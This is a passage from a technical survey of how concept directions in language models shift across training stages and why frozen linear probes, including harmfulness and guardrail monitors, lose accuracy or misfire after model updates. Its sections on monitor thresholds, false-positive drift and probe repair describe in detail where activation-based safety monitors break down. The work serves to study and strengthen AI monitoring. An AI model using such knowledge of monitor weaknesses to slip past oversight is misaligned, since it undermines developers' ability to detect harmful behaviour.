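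Smaller updates make a sharp turn less likely but don't rule it out, because the total movement also depends on whether the updates point the same way. *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* (Dremov, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) measured the alignment between each new gradient and the optimizer's running average of past gradients. It was negative at the start of the cooldown and became slightly positive. The paper's usual cooldown lasts 6,600 steps. If the learning rate falls linearly over that time and all updates point the same way, they add up to 3,300 full-size steps. If they are independent, they add up to about 47, compared with about 81 for the same number of independent updates in the stable phase. So if the cooldown updates were aligned enough, the weights could travel further than in an equally long part of the stable phase.

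Belloni and colleagues report that early in the cooldown, the weights also move along more steeply curved directions of the loss. A short movement along such a direction can change the model's outputs more than a long movement along a flat one.

Cooldown can also change a measured direction by removing noise. Suppose that noise tilts a concept direction by 10° from its average position, each time towards a different random side. In a high-dimensional space, two stable-phase checkpoints then differ by about 14°. If the cooldown removes all the noise, the directions before and after it differ by 10°, less than the difference between two stable-phase checkpoints. An angle measured across a cooldown therefore means little without the angle across a similar stretch of stable training for comparison.

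Averaging the weights of several stable-phase checkpoints also cancels part of the bouncing, so the averaged model can be compared with the cooled one. In *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations*, averaging considerably lowered the loss of a model trained at a constant learning rate, although a full cooldown lowered it further. If a concept's direction in the averaged model matches its direction in the cooled model, the cooldown has mostly removed noise.

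To look for changes inside the model, Dremov and colleagues also fitted a linear probe to each layer of a 210-million-parameter model every 1,000 steps during the cooldown. They started each probe from the model's current readout and trained it to predict the next token. The probes' predictions improved in every layer, with the largest relative gains in the last few. They write that this exploration of feature quality led to no useful conclusions. Because they refitted the probes each time, the improvement shows that the next token became easier to decode, but it doesn't show that any direction turned.

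Wen and colleagues suggest that different tokens may account for the river and the valley's sides. In a toy model that learns only which token follows which, the model learns to predict nearly certain continuations, such as facts, during the stable phase, and improves its probabilities where many continuations are plausible during the cooldown. If large models work the same way, directions for factual concepts should move mainly in the stable phase. But this prediction extrapolates far from the toy model, and Wen and colleagues measured losses, not concept directions.

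### New data during the cooldown

Developers often save their best data for the cooldown. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a mid-training stage in which the data mix changes while the learning rate falls linearly to zero. This stage raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average benchmark score by 10.6 points, to above the 13-billion-parameter model's score before the same stage. Comparing a model before and after this stage doesn't separate the effect of the new data from that of the cooldown, and this would also apply to any change in a concept direction.

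New training data can turn a concept direction without a learning-rate cooldown. In the linear networks that Yang and colleagues solved, each part of a direction grows at a rate that depends on how strongly the corresponding pattern appears in the data. Switching to data with more mathematics changes these rates immediately. The direction may then start to turn faster, but it doesn't jump at the switch.

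A change in a concept direction looks more sudden if the learning-rate cooldown starts when the training data switch. In a linear cooldown to zero, the first tenth of the steps contains 19% of the total learning rate, and the first half contains 75%. Even if the gradient from the new data stays constant, the direction moves fastest right after the switch and then slows down. With only one checkpoint before the switch and one at the end, researchers would see a single large change.

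The most useful control is a cooldown on unchanged data. To separate the two effects fully, one would continue from the same checkpoint in four ways:

| | Constant learning rate | Cooldown |
|---|---|---|
| Old data | Ordinary drift | Effect of the cooldown |
| New data | Effect of the data | Both effects, as in the usual recipe |

Suppose the usual recipe turns a direction by 30°, while a cooldown on the old data turns it no further than ordinary drift does. The new data would then be needed to explain the turn. The constant-rate runs have twice the total learning rate of a linear cooldown with the same number of steps, so saving a checkpoint halfway through them allows a comparison at equal total learning rate.

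Some of this work is already routine. The runs in *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* keep the same data mix during cooldown. Dremov and colleagues repeated each cooldown from the same checkpoint with the data in different orders. Measuring a concept direction in each of those repeats would show how much it varies by chance.

### Harmfulness directions in Olmo 3

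An exploratory study tracked harmfulness directions across 39 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, a later open model from the Allen Institute. The checkpoints cover nearly every stage of training. Of these, 28 come from pretraining, five from midtraining, and two from a stage that trains the model to handle longer texts. The other four are the finished base model and three fine-tuned models.

The researchers took harmless requests from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, and seven kinds of harmful request from the BeaverTails dataset, including requests about violence, financial crime and privacy violations. For each kind, they used 1,000 training prompts and subtracted the average activation on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones. They used activations from layer 15, which best separated harmful from harmless prompts in the final model, and kept the layer and prompts the same across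 checkpoints.

They then computed the cosine between the directions at every pair of checkpoints. Checkpoints closer together in training had more similar directions, but they also formed three blocks: early and middle pretraining, late pretraining up to the base model, and the fine-tuned models. Directions changed gradually within each block and much more between blocks. All seven kinds of harm showed nearly the same pattern.

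This is some of the most direct evidence that concept directions in a language model change at an uneven rate. Unequal gaps between checkpoints could produce such blocks, but the researchers note that boundaries also fall within evenly spaced groups of checkpoints. The study shows the blocks in a heat map but doesn't include the angles between them in degrees.

### What changes at each boundary

In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) define the stages of the base model's training by both the data and the learning-rate schedule, so both change at each boundary, along with other settings.

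| | Pretraining to midtraining | Midtraining to long-context training |
|---|---|---|
| Data | From 5.93 trillion tokens of web pages, papers and code to 100 billion tokens with more mathematics, code, questions and instructions | To 50 billion tokens that combine long documents with midtraining data |
| Learning rate | From a modified cosine schedule to a linear decay | A new 200-step warmup, then another linear decay |
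| Other changes | Fewer tokens per step | Context length rises from 8,192 tokens to about 65,000 |

Based on the checkpoint numbers, pretraining used about 4 million tokens per step and midtraining used at most 2.5 million, since it spread 100 billion tokens over at least 40,000 steps. Smaller batches make gradients noisier, which could itself affect how directions move.

The study's checkpoints can't isolate the effect of the first boundary, between pretraining and midtraining. At 4 million tokens per step, pretraining lasted at least 1.4 million steps, but the study's last pretraining checkpoint is from step 900,000. More than a third of pretraining therefore lies between that checkpoint and the first one from midtraining. Over that stretch, the learning rate fell from about 30% of its peak to 10%. A difference between the two checkpoints could therefore come from ordinary training rather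 than the new data. Ettinger and colleagues have released the intermediate checkpoints, so filling the gap would take no further training.

The boundary between the first two blocks appears to lie within pretraining. Olmo 3 used one data mix throughout pretraining, and its learning rate followed a smooth curve after 2,000 steps of warmup, so neither new data nor the start of a cooldown explains this boundary. The boundary may reflect a transition inside the model, but the study doesn't identify one.

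### A shift shared by all the directions

The study also measured how far the average activation for each class moved from one checkpoint to the next. These averages moved a lot at the start and then in several bursts, with little movement in between. The bursts happened at the same checkpoints for every kind of harm and for the harmless prompts. The researchers conclude that training reshapes the whole activation space, not just the representation of harmfulness.

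Shared movement alone doesn't show that the directions turned, since adding the same vector to every activation would move all the averages without changing the differences between them. The angles between the seven directions and a general harmfulness direction are more informative. They changed sharply in the first few thousand steps, then stayed roughly constant for the rest of pretraining while the directions kept changing. A common rotation would keep the angles constant in this way. If training had instead added the same new component to all seven directions, they would have moved closer together. For example, two directions of length 1 that start 60° apart would be 41° apart after both gained the same perpendicular component of length 1. The researchers leave open whether a single rotation explains the changes. Fitting a Procrustes alignment on unrelated text would help answer this.

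The close agreement between the seven kinds of harm is weaker evidence than it looks, because each direction is the average for one kind of harm minus the same average for harmless Alpaca prompts. If only the harmless average moved, all seven directions would change together. The shared average also makes the directions similar to begin with. If two harmful averages and the harmless one are all equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle, so the two directions have a cosine of 0.5 even if nothing else connects the two kinds of harm. Using a different set of harmless prompts for each kind would remove part of this dependence.

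### The shift at supervised fine-tuning

Every harmfulness direction changed most during supervised fine-tuning, which trains the base model on example requests with suitable answers. The new directions mostly persisted through the next stage, which trains the model to prefer one answer over another, and into the final model.

The study has no checkpoints between the base model and the end of supervised fine-tuning, so the change could have been sudden or gradual. It also doesn't account for the number of fine-tuning steps, so the shift may have been large at each step or may have built up over many steps.

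Midtraining already included instruction data and examples of step-by-step reasoning, but the base model's directions still belonged to the pretraining block. Some exposure to instructions is therefore not enough to produce the change seen at fine-tuning. Other possible causes include the larger share of instruction data, different learning rates, and training with safety-related examples, but the study doesn't separate their effects.

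A common rotation cannot explain all of the change, because it would have preserved the angles between directions, and the directions for privacy violations and hate speech moved closer to general harmfulness during fine-tuning. The lengths of the directions changed only slightly after early pretraining. If fine-tuning had left an old direction in place and added a perpendicular component, a turn of 60° would have doubled its length. So unless the turn was small, part of the old component must have shrunk or rotated.

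Some directions computed during pretraining still separated harmful from harmless prompts after fine-tuning. A direction computed at step 1,000 or 10,000 worked throughout pretraining but did worse on the fine-tuned models, while one computed after about step 80,000 worked well both during pretraining and after fine-tuning. The spread within each class had shrunk by several orders of magnitude during pretraining, so the classes could stay apart even when projected onto a direction that no longer matched the fine-tuned model's own.

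The researchers also used the directions to steer the final model by adding multiples of them to its activations. Without steering, the model refused about 31% of a mixture of harmful and harmless requests. Directions from the earliest checkpoints mostly made its answers incoherent. Those from about step 100,000 onward began to change the refusal rate predictably, and those from the fine-tuned models had much stronger effects. Adding the direction could make the model refuse nearly everything, but subtracting it lowered refusals only modestly.

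### What the early directions measured

The early harmfulness directions may have had little to do with harm. Even near the start of training, they separated harmful from harmless prompts with a very high AUROC, because the two datasets differ in vocabulary and style. When a language model reworded the test prompts, the early AUROC fell to between about 0.6 and 0.8 for some kinds of harm. For violence and privacy violations, it stayed near its maximum even in the untrained model, so some surface cue evidently remained.

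The most convincing test replaced the harmful content of a prompt with something benign but kept its structure. On these pairs, the untrained model's direction performed close to chance, and directions from later in training did progressively better. When the researchers also paraphrased the benign versions, so that the pairs differed in structure again, the early directions' scores went back up.

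Early in training, the difference between the two averages consists mainly of surface features such as word choice. If the model later develops a component for harm, adding it to the surface features turns the direction, even if neither part rotates. Computing the directions from the structurally matched prompts would show how much of the turning comes from this change in composition. The stable angles later in pretraining suggest that this change isn't the only cause.

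A control with random labels shows another problem with relying on AUROC. The researchers shuffled the harmful and harmless labels of the training prompts 20 times and recomputed the direction each time. The average AUROC on the real test labels was 0.51, close to chance, but individual scores varied much more at later checkpoints. Once the two classes are tightly clustered, a slight imbalance in the shuffled labels can produce a direction that separates them well. This may be why the direction from the untrained model scored low at early checkpoints but high at later ones.

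### Fine-tuning with a small adapter

Developers often leave a model's weights unchanged and train only a small addition to them, called an adapter. The simplest kind has rank one. It adds a matrix b·aᵀ to an existing weight matrix W, so that an input x produces

Wx + (a·x)b.

Everything the adapter adds lies along the vector b. If two class averages at the input differ by δ, their difference at the output is Wδ + (a·δ)b.

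Even when b turns sharply, a concept direction may turn only slightly. Suppose Wδ has length 1 and the adapter's contribution has length 0.05, at right angles to it. If b turns by 90° and stays perpendicular to Wδ, the concept direction turns by only 4°. If the contribution instead has length 1, the same turn of b turns the concept direction by 60°.

The length matters most at the start of fine-tuning, because developers usually initialize b at zero and noise can most easily change its angle while it is short. A study that reports that an adapter vector turned therefore also needs to report the length of (a·δ)b for that concept. Later layers transform the adapter's contribution further, so the study would still have to measure the concept's direction in those layers separately.

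### Direction change under reinforcement learning

*Beyond Fixed Directions* examined how reinforcement learning changes the direction that separates reasoning tasks from factual questions. It compared a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, with a version trained with GRPO, an algorithm that scores each answer relative to other answers to the same problem. The test prompts were 200 mathematics problems and 200 trivia questions of similar length.

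The direction changed greatly, but the distinction stayed as easy to decode. Averaged over the model's 28 layers, the cosine between the old and new directions was 0.453 for differences of class means and 0.445 for probe weights, both equivalent to an angle of about 63°. The change was small in the first layers and largest around layer 15, where the cosine was 0.17. A probe fitted before training and one refitted afterwards both had an AUROC of 1.00, and the best accuracy fell only from 99.75% to 99.5%.

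The paper presents its separate measure of representation drift as confirmation, but the two measures agree only in part. Drift rose with depth, from 0.01 in the first layer to 0.51 in the last, while the concept direction had partly recovered its old alignment in the later layers. Whatever caused the large shift in the final-layer activations affected this distinction less than it affected others.

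Reinforcement learning may not account for the whole 63°. The paper compares its own implementation of the base model with a public checkpoint that someone else trained. If that checkpoint started from slightly different weights, some of the change happened before reinforcement learning began. The angle is also much larger than in *Capsule Lens*, where 200 steps of PPO turned concepts by 11° to 15°, although the models, concepts and amounts of training differ.

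The direction may also largely separate mathematical language from trivia, since a classifier that used only word frequencies reached 96% accuracy on the same prompts. The public checkpoint's name indicates that its training used GSM8K, which supplied some of the mathematics prompts, so reinforcement learning may have changed how the model represents those particular problems rather than reasoning in general.

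The result matters for methods that compute a direction once and keep using it. DiRL, for example, computes a direction for reasoning versus memorization before reinforcement learning and uses it to guide exploration throughout. *Beyond Fixed Directions* doesn't test whether the change in direction makes DiRL less effective, and the original direction can remain useful after the model's own has moved away from it. The paper suggests re-estimating the direction during training but doesn't test this.

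It also can't show when the direction turned, because it compares only the two endpoints. A sudden turn is plausible under GRPO, which scores each answer against its group's average, so a problem provides no reward signal if every answer fails. With eight answers per problem and a 1% success rate, only 8% of problems produce both a success and a failure. This rises to 57% at a 10% success rate and to over 99% at 50%. As the model improves, more problems provide a signal, so a component that helps it succeed could grow slowly at first and then quickly. If that component also distinguished reasoning from factual questions, the direction would turn quickly as well. Checkpoints saved throughout the run would show whether it turned when the success rate rose or drifted steadily from the start.

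## How a probe fitted before a transition fails after it

A frozen probe's accuracy depends on how far the concept's direction has turned, how far apart the two classes are relative to their spread, and where the classes now lie relative to the probe's threshold. For classes with a simple shape, one formula combines all three.

### The accuracy of a frozen probe

Suppose that examples with and without the concept are equally common, and that each class is a Gaussian cloud with standard deviation σ in every direction. The probe fitted at the old checkpoint has a direction w of length 1, which points from one class mean to the other, and a threshold halfway between them. At the new checkpoint, the class means are a distance D apart, along a direction at an angle θ to w.

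The probe's score depends only on an activation's component along w. Along w, the class means now differ by D·cos θ, and each class still has standard deviation σ because the clouds are equally wide in every direction. Let s = D/σ be the separation of the classes, and let m be the number of standard deviations by which the midpoint between them has moved above the old threshold. The average positive example then scores ½s·cos θ + m standard deviations above the threshold, and the average negative example scores ½s·cos θ − m below it. So

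accuracy = ½Φ(½s·cos θ + m) + ½Φ(½s·cos θ − m),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z.

The AUROC is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. The difference between their scores has mean s·cos θ and standard deviation √2, so the AUROC is Φ(s·cos θ/√2), which doesn't depend on m.

| Separation s | Cosine | Midpoint shift m | Accuracy | AUROC |
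|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 97.7% | 0.998 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 84.1% | 0.921 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0 | 57.9% | 0.611 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 75.0% | 0.998 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 0 | 84.1% | 0.921 |

With a separation of 4, the probe loses 14 points of accuracy when the concept direction turns by 60°, and it does little better than guessing when the direction turns by 84°. With a separation of 20, the probe is still 84.1% accurate after an 84° turn. Good transfer between checkpoints therefore doesn't prove that the direction is stable.

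The closest published formula comes from the linear-network theory of Yang and colleagues, which gives the error of a shape probe fitted on red objects and applied to blue ones. The same algebra works for a probe fitted on an old checkpoint and applied to a new one. Yang and colleagues re-centre the scores first, so their formula has no m. Their σ is the spread along the probe's direction, so the clouds don't have to be equally wide in every direction.

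In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) compared the formula with real models. He fitted probes for unsafe requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, a chat model and a model fine-tuned on a stronger model's written reasoning. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had turned by 17° to 35°, but the AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

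The formula accounts for most of this stability. A probe with an AUROC of 0.93 would still have 0.90 after a turn of 30°. The classes were also slightly easier to separate in the successors, which made up for some of the loss. But on the reasoning models, the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the available separation, more than the 82% to 86% that the angles alone would imply. Real clouds are wider in some directions than in others, and a logistic probe doesn't point exactly along the difference of class means, so part of the turn can be perpendicular to the probe's weights, where it has no effect on the score. Tsatsos concludes that the angle is a poor guide to whether a probe still works.

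### Common rotation

A common rotation lowers the cosine for many concepts at once, though not equally. It also tends to move the midpoint, because the average activation is often far from zero and rotates too. Suppose this average is 10 standard deviations long and perpendicular to w. A rotation that tilts it by 12° towards w moves the midpoint by about 2 standard deviations. With a separation of 4, accuracy drops from 97.7% to about 73%, although the concept's direction turned by only 12°.

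To repair the probe, researchers can run the same texts through the checkpoints from before and after the transition, fit a Procrustes alignment to the paired activations, and use it to rotate the new activations back before applying the old probe. The alignment needs no labels. The texts should be unrelated to the probe's examples, so that any recovery in the probe's performance reflects a rotation of the whole space.

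*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that probe performance fell to near chance within 1,500 steps of continued training. Rotation alone corrected about half of the drift. A general linear map with a constant shift, also fitted on unlabelled pairs, restored the original performance in all nine cases.

That complete recovery is weaker evidence of shared movement than it may appear, because a general linear map can stretch the space and move each direction separately. It can therefore undo the rotation of a single concept, provided that the texts used to fit the map vary in that concept. Only the half that a rotation recovers suggests that the concepts rotated together. Alignment can also do harm, as it did when He and colleagues rotated Pythia-1B's final readout to match an earlier one.

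Another approach avoids estimating the rotation. A relative representation describes an activation by its similarity to the activations of a fixed set of anchor texts in the same model. Rotating all the activations together doesn't change their cosine similarities, but adding the same vector to every activation generally does. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tested probes built on anchors. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on 256 examples of refusals lowered the scores of standard probes by 8.1 points. The probes with a global set of anchors lost an average of 0.1 to 1.2 points across the updates tested on that model.

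### Rotation of one concept

If only one concept's direction turns, its probe loses AUROC while probes for other concepts keep theirs. An alignment fitted on unrelated text doesn't help. Refitting the probe makes it work again and is the safest repair, but it needs labelled examples at the new checkpoint. If the direction turned because a new component was added, the old component is still there and the frozen probe may need no repair.

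Duan (2026) ran the largest test of frozen probes in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, with 2,520 comparisons on two instruction-tuned models, covering four concepts, six layers and twelve kinds of update. How much the probes degraded depended on the update and the concept. Quantization, which stores weights or activations with fewer bits, lowered the AUROC by 0.05 or more in 1.9% of cases, while fine-tuning with small adapters did so in 43% to 54%. Over all the updates, probes for private personal information had a drop this large in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for probes that separate unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them.

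The privacy probes were weaker to begin with, so those differences don't prove that the concepts turned by different amounts. Their median AUROC was 0.848, against 0.993 for the unsafe-request probes. According to the formula, a 45° turn would lower the privacy figure by 0.08 and the unsafe-request figure by 0.03. The actual median drops were 0.089 and 0.005, which would correspond to turns of about 47° and 23°. This conversion is rough because the medians mix very different updates, but it suggests that the weaker starting point explains only part of the difference between the drops.

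Refitting recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC in the 42 cases that Duan checked, so fine-tuning had mostly moved the information rather than removed it. In a smaller test, linear maps fitted on unlabelled pairs also repaired all 111 probes that needed it. Duan counted a probe as repaired if it recovered half of its loss, which is a lenient standard, but the privacy probes returned almost exactly to their original scores. For the reason given above, these repairs don't show whether all concepts moved in the same way.

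Comparing frozen and refitted probes is also the natural way to tell whether a probe is misaligned or the information is lost. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, used both on post-training checkpoints of OLMo models to decode which item in a list belonged to a given name. The accuracies of the frozen and refitted probes changed differently. A gap between them shows that the frozen probe no longer fits the model, but not whether its direction or its threshold is wrong.

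A probe on the same concept may also need refitting at one position and not at another. *Represented but misread* (2026) moved probes for a text's authorship between base models and their final, post-trained versions. At the positions of the text, the average loss of separation between classes was at most 0.15 standard deviations at any depth. For classes 4 standard deviations apart, that would lower accuracy from 97.7% to 97.3%. At the position where the model forms its answer, post-training reorganized the information and in some models degraded it.

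### A moved midpoint

Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change their order, so the AUROC stays the same. Accuracy can still fall sharply, as in the 75.0% row of the table, where the probe flags almost every positive example but also half of the negative ones. Readers cannot detect this failure from AUROC alone.

Monitors are especially sensitive to shifts in probe scores because developers usually set their thresholds to flag very few harmless inputs. For a false-positive rate of 1%, the threshold lies 2.33 standard deviations above the average harmless score. If scores shift upward by 0.27 standard deviations, the rate doubles. The same shift would lower the accuracy of a probe with a threshold midway between the two class averages only from 97.7% to 97.3%.

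Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, fitted probes for harmful requests on public models, set a 1% threshold, and applied both unchanged to an updated model. Across 18 comparisons, the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten and fell by more than half in one. The AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058.

In the most extreme case, going from the base version of Mistral-7B to its chat version raised the false-positive rate from 1.01% to 15.12%. If the scores were Gaussian with an unchanged spread, a shift of 1.3 standard deviations in their mean would account for this. The probe can also miss more harmful requests. Between versions 0.1 and 0.2 of the Mistral chat model, the share it caught fell from 74% to 37%, while the AUROC went from 0.978 to 0.973.

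Nine of the ten increases came from updates to base models, and one from an update to an already post-trained model. But Shire and Kim mostly used different input formats and ways of averaging activations for these two groups, so the kind of update may not explain the difference.

The probe's false-positive rate can be corrected without new labels by setting a new threshold on stored prompts already known to be harmless. With 1,000 such prompts, this brought the rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in all nine comparisons where it was tried. A new threshold can't improve how the probe ranks prompts, so the share of harmful requests it catches still depends on how well the old direction works in the new model.

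The probe's threshold needs checking again after any alignment of the new activations with the old ones. Rotating the activations back with Procrustes alignment left the false-positive rate more than a factor of 1.5 from its target in 13 of 27 tests, and a more flexible linear map did so in all 27, even though the AUROC stayed high.

### Changed scale or noise

Training can also change how widely the scores spread. If every activation doubles in length, the class means and the noise both double, so the AUROC stays the same. A threshold set at the midpoint between the class means still works if that midpoint is zero. Otherwise, the midpoint moves away from the threshold, and rescaling the activations to their old size corrects the mismatch.

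If the noise doubles but the class means stay in place, the separation falls from 4 to 2 and accuracy falls to 84.1%, as it does after a turn of 60°. Refitting the probe distinguishes the two cases. It restores accuracy to 97.7% after a turn, but accuracy stays at 84.1% after a rise in noise because the classes overlap more. No threshold, rescaling or rotation can then restore the old accuracy at that layer.

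The false-positive rate depends on the spread of the scores as well as their mean. Shire and Kim estimated each new rate by adjusting the old scores of harmless prompts to have the new mean and standard deviation. In 63 comparisons they specified in advance, the estimate was within a factor of 1.5 of the true rate 90% of the time, compared with 73% when they adjusted only the mean. For the 22 rates that had changed noticeably, the figures were 77% and 41%. The calculation uses scores from the updated model, so it can explain a change but can't forecast one.

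Rescaling can itself move the threshold. Many probes standardize each entry of the activation by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, computed on balanced training data. Shire and Kim recomputed these values on the new model. When they used balanced data, the false-positive rate was 1.01 to 1.71 times its target. When they used ordinary traffic, of which 1% was harmful, the rate was roughly 5 to 10 times the target on one dataset and over 20 times on another.

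The formula explains most of this. The average lies midway between the classes on balanced data but close to the harmless mean on mostly harmless data, so subtracting it in the second case raises every score by about half the separation. An AUROC of 0.917, typical of the first dataset, corresponds to a separation of 1.96. Half of that, 0.98, would raise a false-positive rate of 1% to about 9%.

### A probe that read a surface cue

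A probe fitted before a transition may detect a cue that correlates with the concept instead of the concept itself. For example, much of the success of the early harmfulness directions in Olmo 3 came from differences in wording between two datasets. Such a probe can keep a high AUROC on its original test data through every later transition but fail to detect the concept in examples without the cue. If training later shrinks the cue's contribution to the activations, the probe fails on its original test data too.

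Refitting on the same examples doesn't solve the problem, because a new probe can find the same cue. The solution is to collect examples in which the cue is equally common in both classes, then refit. A classifier that receives only the text is a useful baseline. Tsatsos used prompts in which safe requests, such as one about killing a Python process, deliberately contain alarming words. His best text-only classifier, which used short sequences of characters, reached an AUROC of 0.73, while the probes reached 0.88 to 0.93. On prompts from another source, the probes' advantage shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20.

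A probe that generalizes to a second source may still rely on something that training didn't produce. In the simulation by Kutluozen and colleagues, very wide networks with random weights also transferred well to new conditions.

These are the causes with their typical symptoms. Several can occur together.

| Cause | Symptom | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Common rotation | AUROC falls for many concepts; an alignment fitted on unrelated text restores it | Procrustes alignment, then a new threshold |
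| Rotation of one concept | AUROC falls for that concept; such an alignment doesn't help, but a refit does | Full refit |
| Moved midpoint | AUROC holds; false positives rise and misses fall, or the reverse | New threshold |
| Changed scale | AUROC holds; all scores spread out or shrink together | Rescaling or a new threshold |
| More noise | AUROC falls, and a refitted probe does worse than before too | None at that layer |
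| Surface cue | Scores are good on the original test data but poor on matched examples | New examples, then a refit |

### Noise tolerance in OLMo-2 1B

A probe's accuracy often reaches its ceiling early in training and then reveals little about how the concept is changing. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* therefore measures how much noise a probe can withstand. The study fits a linear probe to every layer at each of 37 checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, from step 0 to step 36,000. It then adds increasing levels of Gaussian noise, from 0.1 to 100, to the test activations. The *critical noise* is the lowest level at which accuracy drops below 60%.

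The study fitted four kinds of probe, each on pairs of sentences that differ in a word or two. It defined a probe's onset as the first checkpoint at which accuracy, averaged over all layers, reached 70%.

| Concept | Example of the difference | Accuracy from word counts alone | Onset (step) | Accuracy at step 36,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral words | "betrayed" or "greeted" | 86% | 1,000 | 96% |
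| Sentiment | "excellent" or "terrible" | 80% | 2,000 | 98% |
| Compositional moral pairs | lying "to protect" or "to humiliate" someone | 63% | 5,000 | 77% |
| Syntax | "the finished report" or "finished the report" | 59% | 6,000 | 77% |

The onsets occur in the same order as the word-count accuracies. The early onset for moral words therefore marks when the model starts to separate morally loaded vocabulary, not when it starts to represent morality. The compositional onset is also uncertain, since it fell at step 4,000 for two data splits and at step 7,000 for two others.

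A different test gives better evidence for the compositional concept. The study fitted probes on three types of sentence pair and tested them on a fourth, which shared almost none of the deciding words. In the finished model, the probes reached 85% accuracy, compared with 60% for word counts. During training, accuracy on this test passed 70% by step 3,000 and levelled off near 82% by step 9,000.

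The study describes the rise for moral words and sentiment as step-like at this spacing of checkpoints. In its noise-test run, the rise for moral words is less abrupt, from 59% at step 0 to 73% at step 1,000 and 94% at step 4,000. All these probes were refitted at each checkpoint, so the onsets don't show when a concept's direction turned.

Rescaling every layer's activations to the same size removed most of the long hidden change that the noise test had seemed to reveal. Before rescaling, average critical noise for moral words peaked at about 18 between steps 4,000 and 10,000, then fell to 4.7 by step 36,000, while accuracy barely moved. Late layers withstood 7 to 15 times as much noise as early ones, but their activations were about eight times larger, so the same noise disturbed them less. After rescaling, late layers withstood about twice as much noise as early ones, and average critical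 noise stayed nearly flat, going from 13.8 to 15.0.

The study treats this confound as a problem only when comparing layers, and recommends the unscaled measure for comparisons within one layer. That advice is doubtful across checkpoints. Dividing by each layer's activation size removed a decline that early, middle and late layers all shared. It could not have done so if those sizes had stayed constant during training, so comparisons between checkpoints also need rescaling.

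Even after rescaling, noise tolerance doesn't measure tolerance to rotation. Under the assumptions of the formula, adding noise with standard deviation ν raises the total spread along w to √(σ² + ν²). Accuracy falls to 60% when that spread is about twice the distance D between the class means. If σ is small by comparison, the critical noise is therefore about 2D and barely depends on σ.

Rotation tolerance depends on D/σ instead. Suppose two concepts both have D = 4, but σ is 1 for the first and 0.2 for the second. Their critical noise is almost the same, at 7.8 and 7.9, but after a turn of 84°, a frozen probe is 57.9% accurate for the first and 84.1% accurate for the second. Neither critical noise nor rotation tolerance predicts how far a direction will turn.

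### When to refit

Stage boundaries alone are a poor guide to when a probe needs refitting, because they can miss changes in a concept's direction and raise false alarms. Estimating the local learning coefficient also takes far more compute than running a probe on a few hundred examples.

Other indirect signals have similar problems. Shire and Kim found that the overall similarity of activations between Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B was at least 0.993 out of 1 at every layer tested, yet the frozen threshold produced about three times as many false positives after the update. A rule based on AUROC flagged only 2% of the cases in which the false-positive rate had doubled or halved. A check that estimated the new rate from the mean and spread of scores on stored harmless prompts flagged 92% of those cases and correctly cleared 90% of the others.

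The most direct check is to run the frozen probe on a small labelled test set at each new checkpoint. With 200 examples, a drop in accuracy from 97.7% to 84.1% raises the expected number of errors from about 5 to about 32, which is easy to detect. Monitors with strict thresholds need more harmless examples. If the false-positive rate doubles from 1% to 2%, the expected number of false alarms rises from 1 to 2 among 100 harmless prompts, but from 10 to 20 among 1,000. The set should also include examples matched for wording, because otherwise a probe that relies on a surface cue will pass every time.

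Developers who maintain many probes may not be able to check them all at once. Duan trained a model to predict which probes an update would damage, using only information available before testing the updated model. Checking 30% of the probes in the order the model ranked them revealed up to 38 percentage points more of the failures than using simpler rankings. Duan recommends using such predictions to decide which probes to test first, but not to replace testing.

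Known changes to the data or objective are good times to test a probe, but a single test at the end of a stage can miss its worst errors. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B on a safety dataset for 25, 100 and 400 steps. After 25 steps, the false-positive rate in the worst layer was 21 times its target, and after 100 steps it was about 10 times. At a layer they followed throughout, the average activation on harmless prompts had also moved about twice as far after 25 steps as after 100 or 400. In this case the probe was least reliable shortly after the change, but they used only one training seed, so the exact course may vary.
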